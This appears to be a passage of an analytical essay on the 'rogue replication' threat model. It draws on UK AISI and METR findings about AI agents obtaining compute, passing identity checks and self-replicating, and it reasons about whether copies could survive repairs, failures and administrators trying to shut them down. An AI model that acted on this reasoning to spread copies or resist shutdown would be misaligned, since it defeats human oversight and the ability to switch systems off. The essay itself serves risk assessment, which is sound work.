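The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, draws on two years of tests. The report found fast increases in self-replication capabilities, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that models increasingly succeeded in controlled environments at tasks such as obtaining computing resources and passing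 identity checks.

Both tasks concern getting started, so a model could pass them and still be unable to repair a failed database three months later. In addition, the institute's report concerns frontier systems, so its rising scores are weak evidence about models that fit on one GPU.

METR, which measures what AI agents can do by themselves, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to a machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a separate evaluation threshold for this threat, according to the same summary, and chose to concentrate on core abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy. The summary may omit qualifications, so it is weak evidence of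 METR's exact position.

The survival arithmetic supports some concern about future models. If p rose from 0.59 to 0.9, the average number of faults before the first failure would rise from 2.4 to 10, and at 0.99 it would reach 100. The same gain in p adds more time when p is already high, so a series of modest benchmark gains could turn a system that lasts weeks into one that lasts years. Small models have improved quickly at diagnosis, as Qwen3.5-27B's results in Cloud-OpsBench show. If a model runs on hardware its operator controls, its maker also can't stop it by withdrawing access.

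Skill at operations may not be the limiting factor, however. If each copy of a system started more than one replacement before it failed, the number of copies would grow even if none could repair anything. The limit would then be access to computers and money, which the AISI tasks concern. A system on rented servers would leave broken hardware to the hosting company, but that company could also close its account. On this view, better repairs would matter mainly when replacements are hard to obtain.

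The two arguments differ on how easily a system can replace a failed copy, and the repair benchmarks provide no evidence on this. Copies also share faults, so one expired credential or code bug could stop many of them at once. A population of copies is therefore less durable than the failure rate of a single copy suggests.

The benchmarks also don't include people who want to switch the system off. An injected fault doesn't change in response to a repair, but a person who finds a service running again can remove its access, disconnect its network or cut its power. The closest test is the Incident-Arena task in which an outside process kept restoring a database fault. That process only repeated a single fault, so even passing the task every time would have shown little about an agent's chances against a determined administrator.
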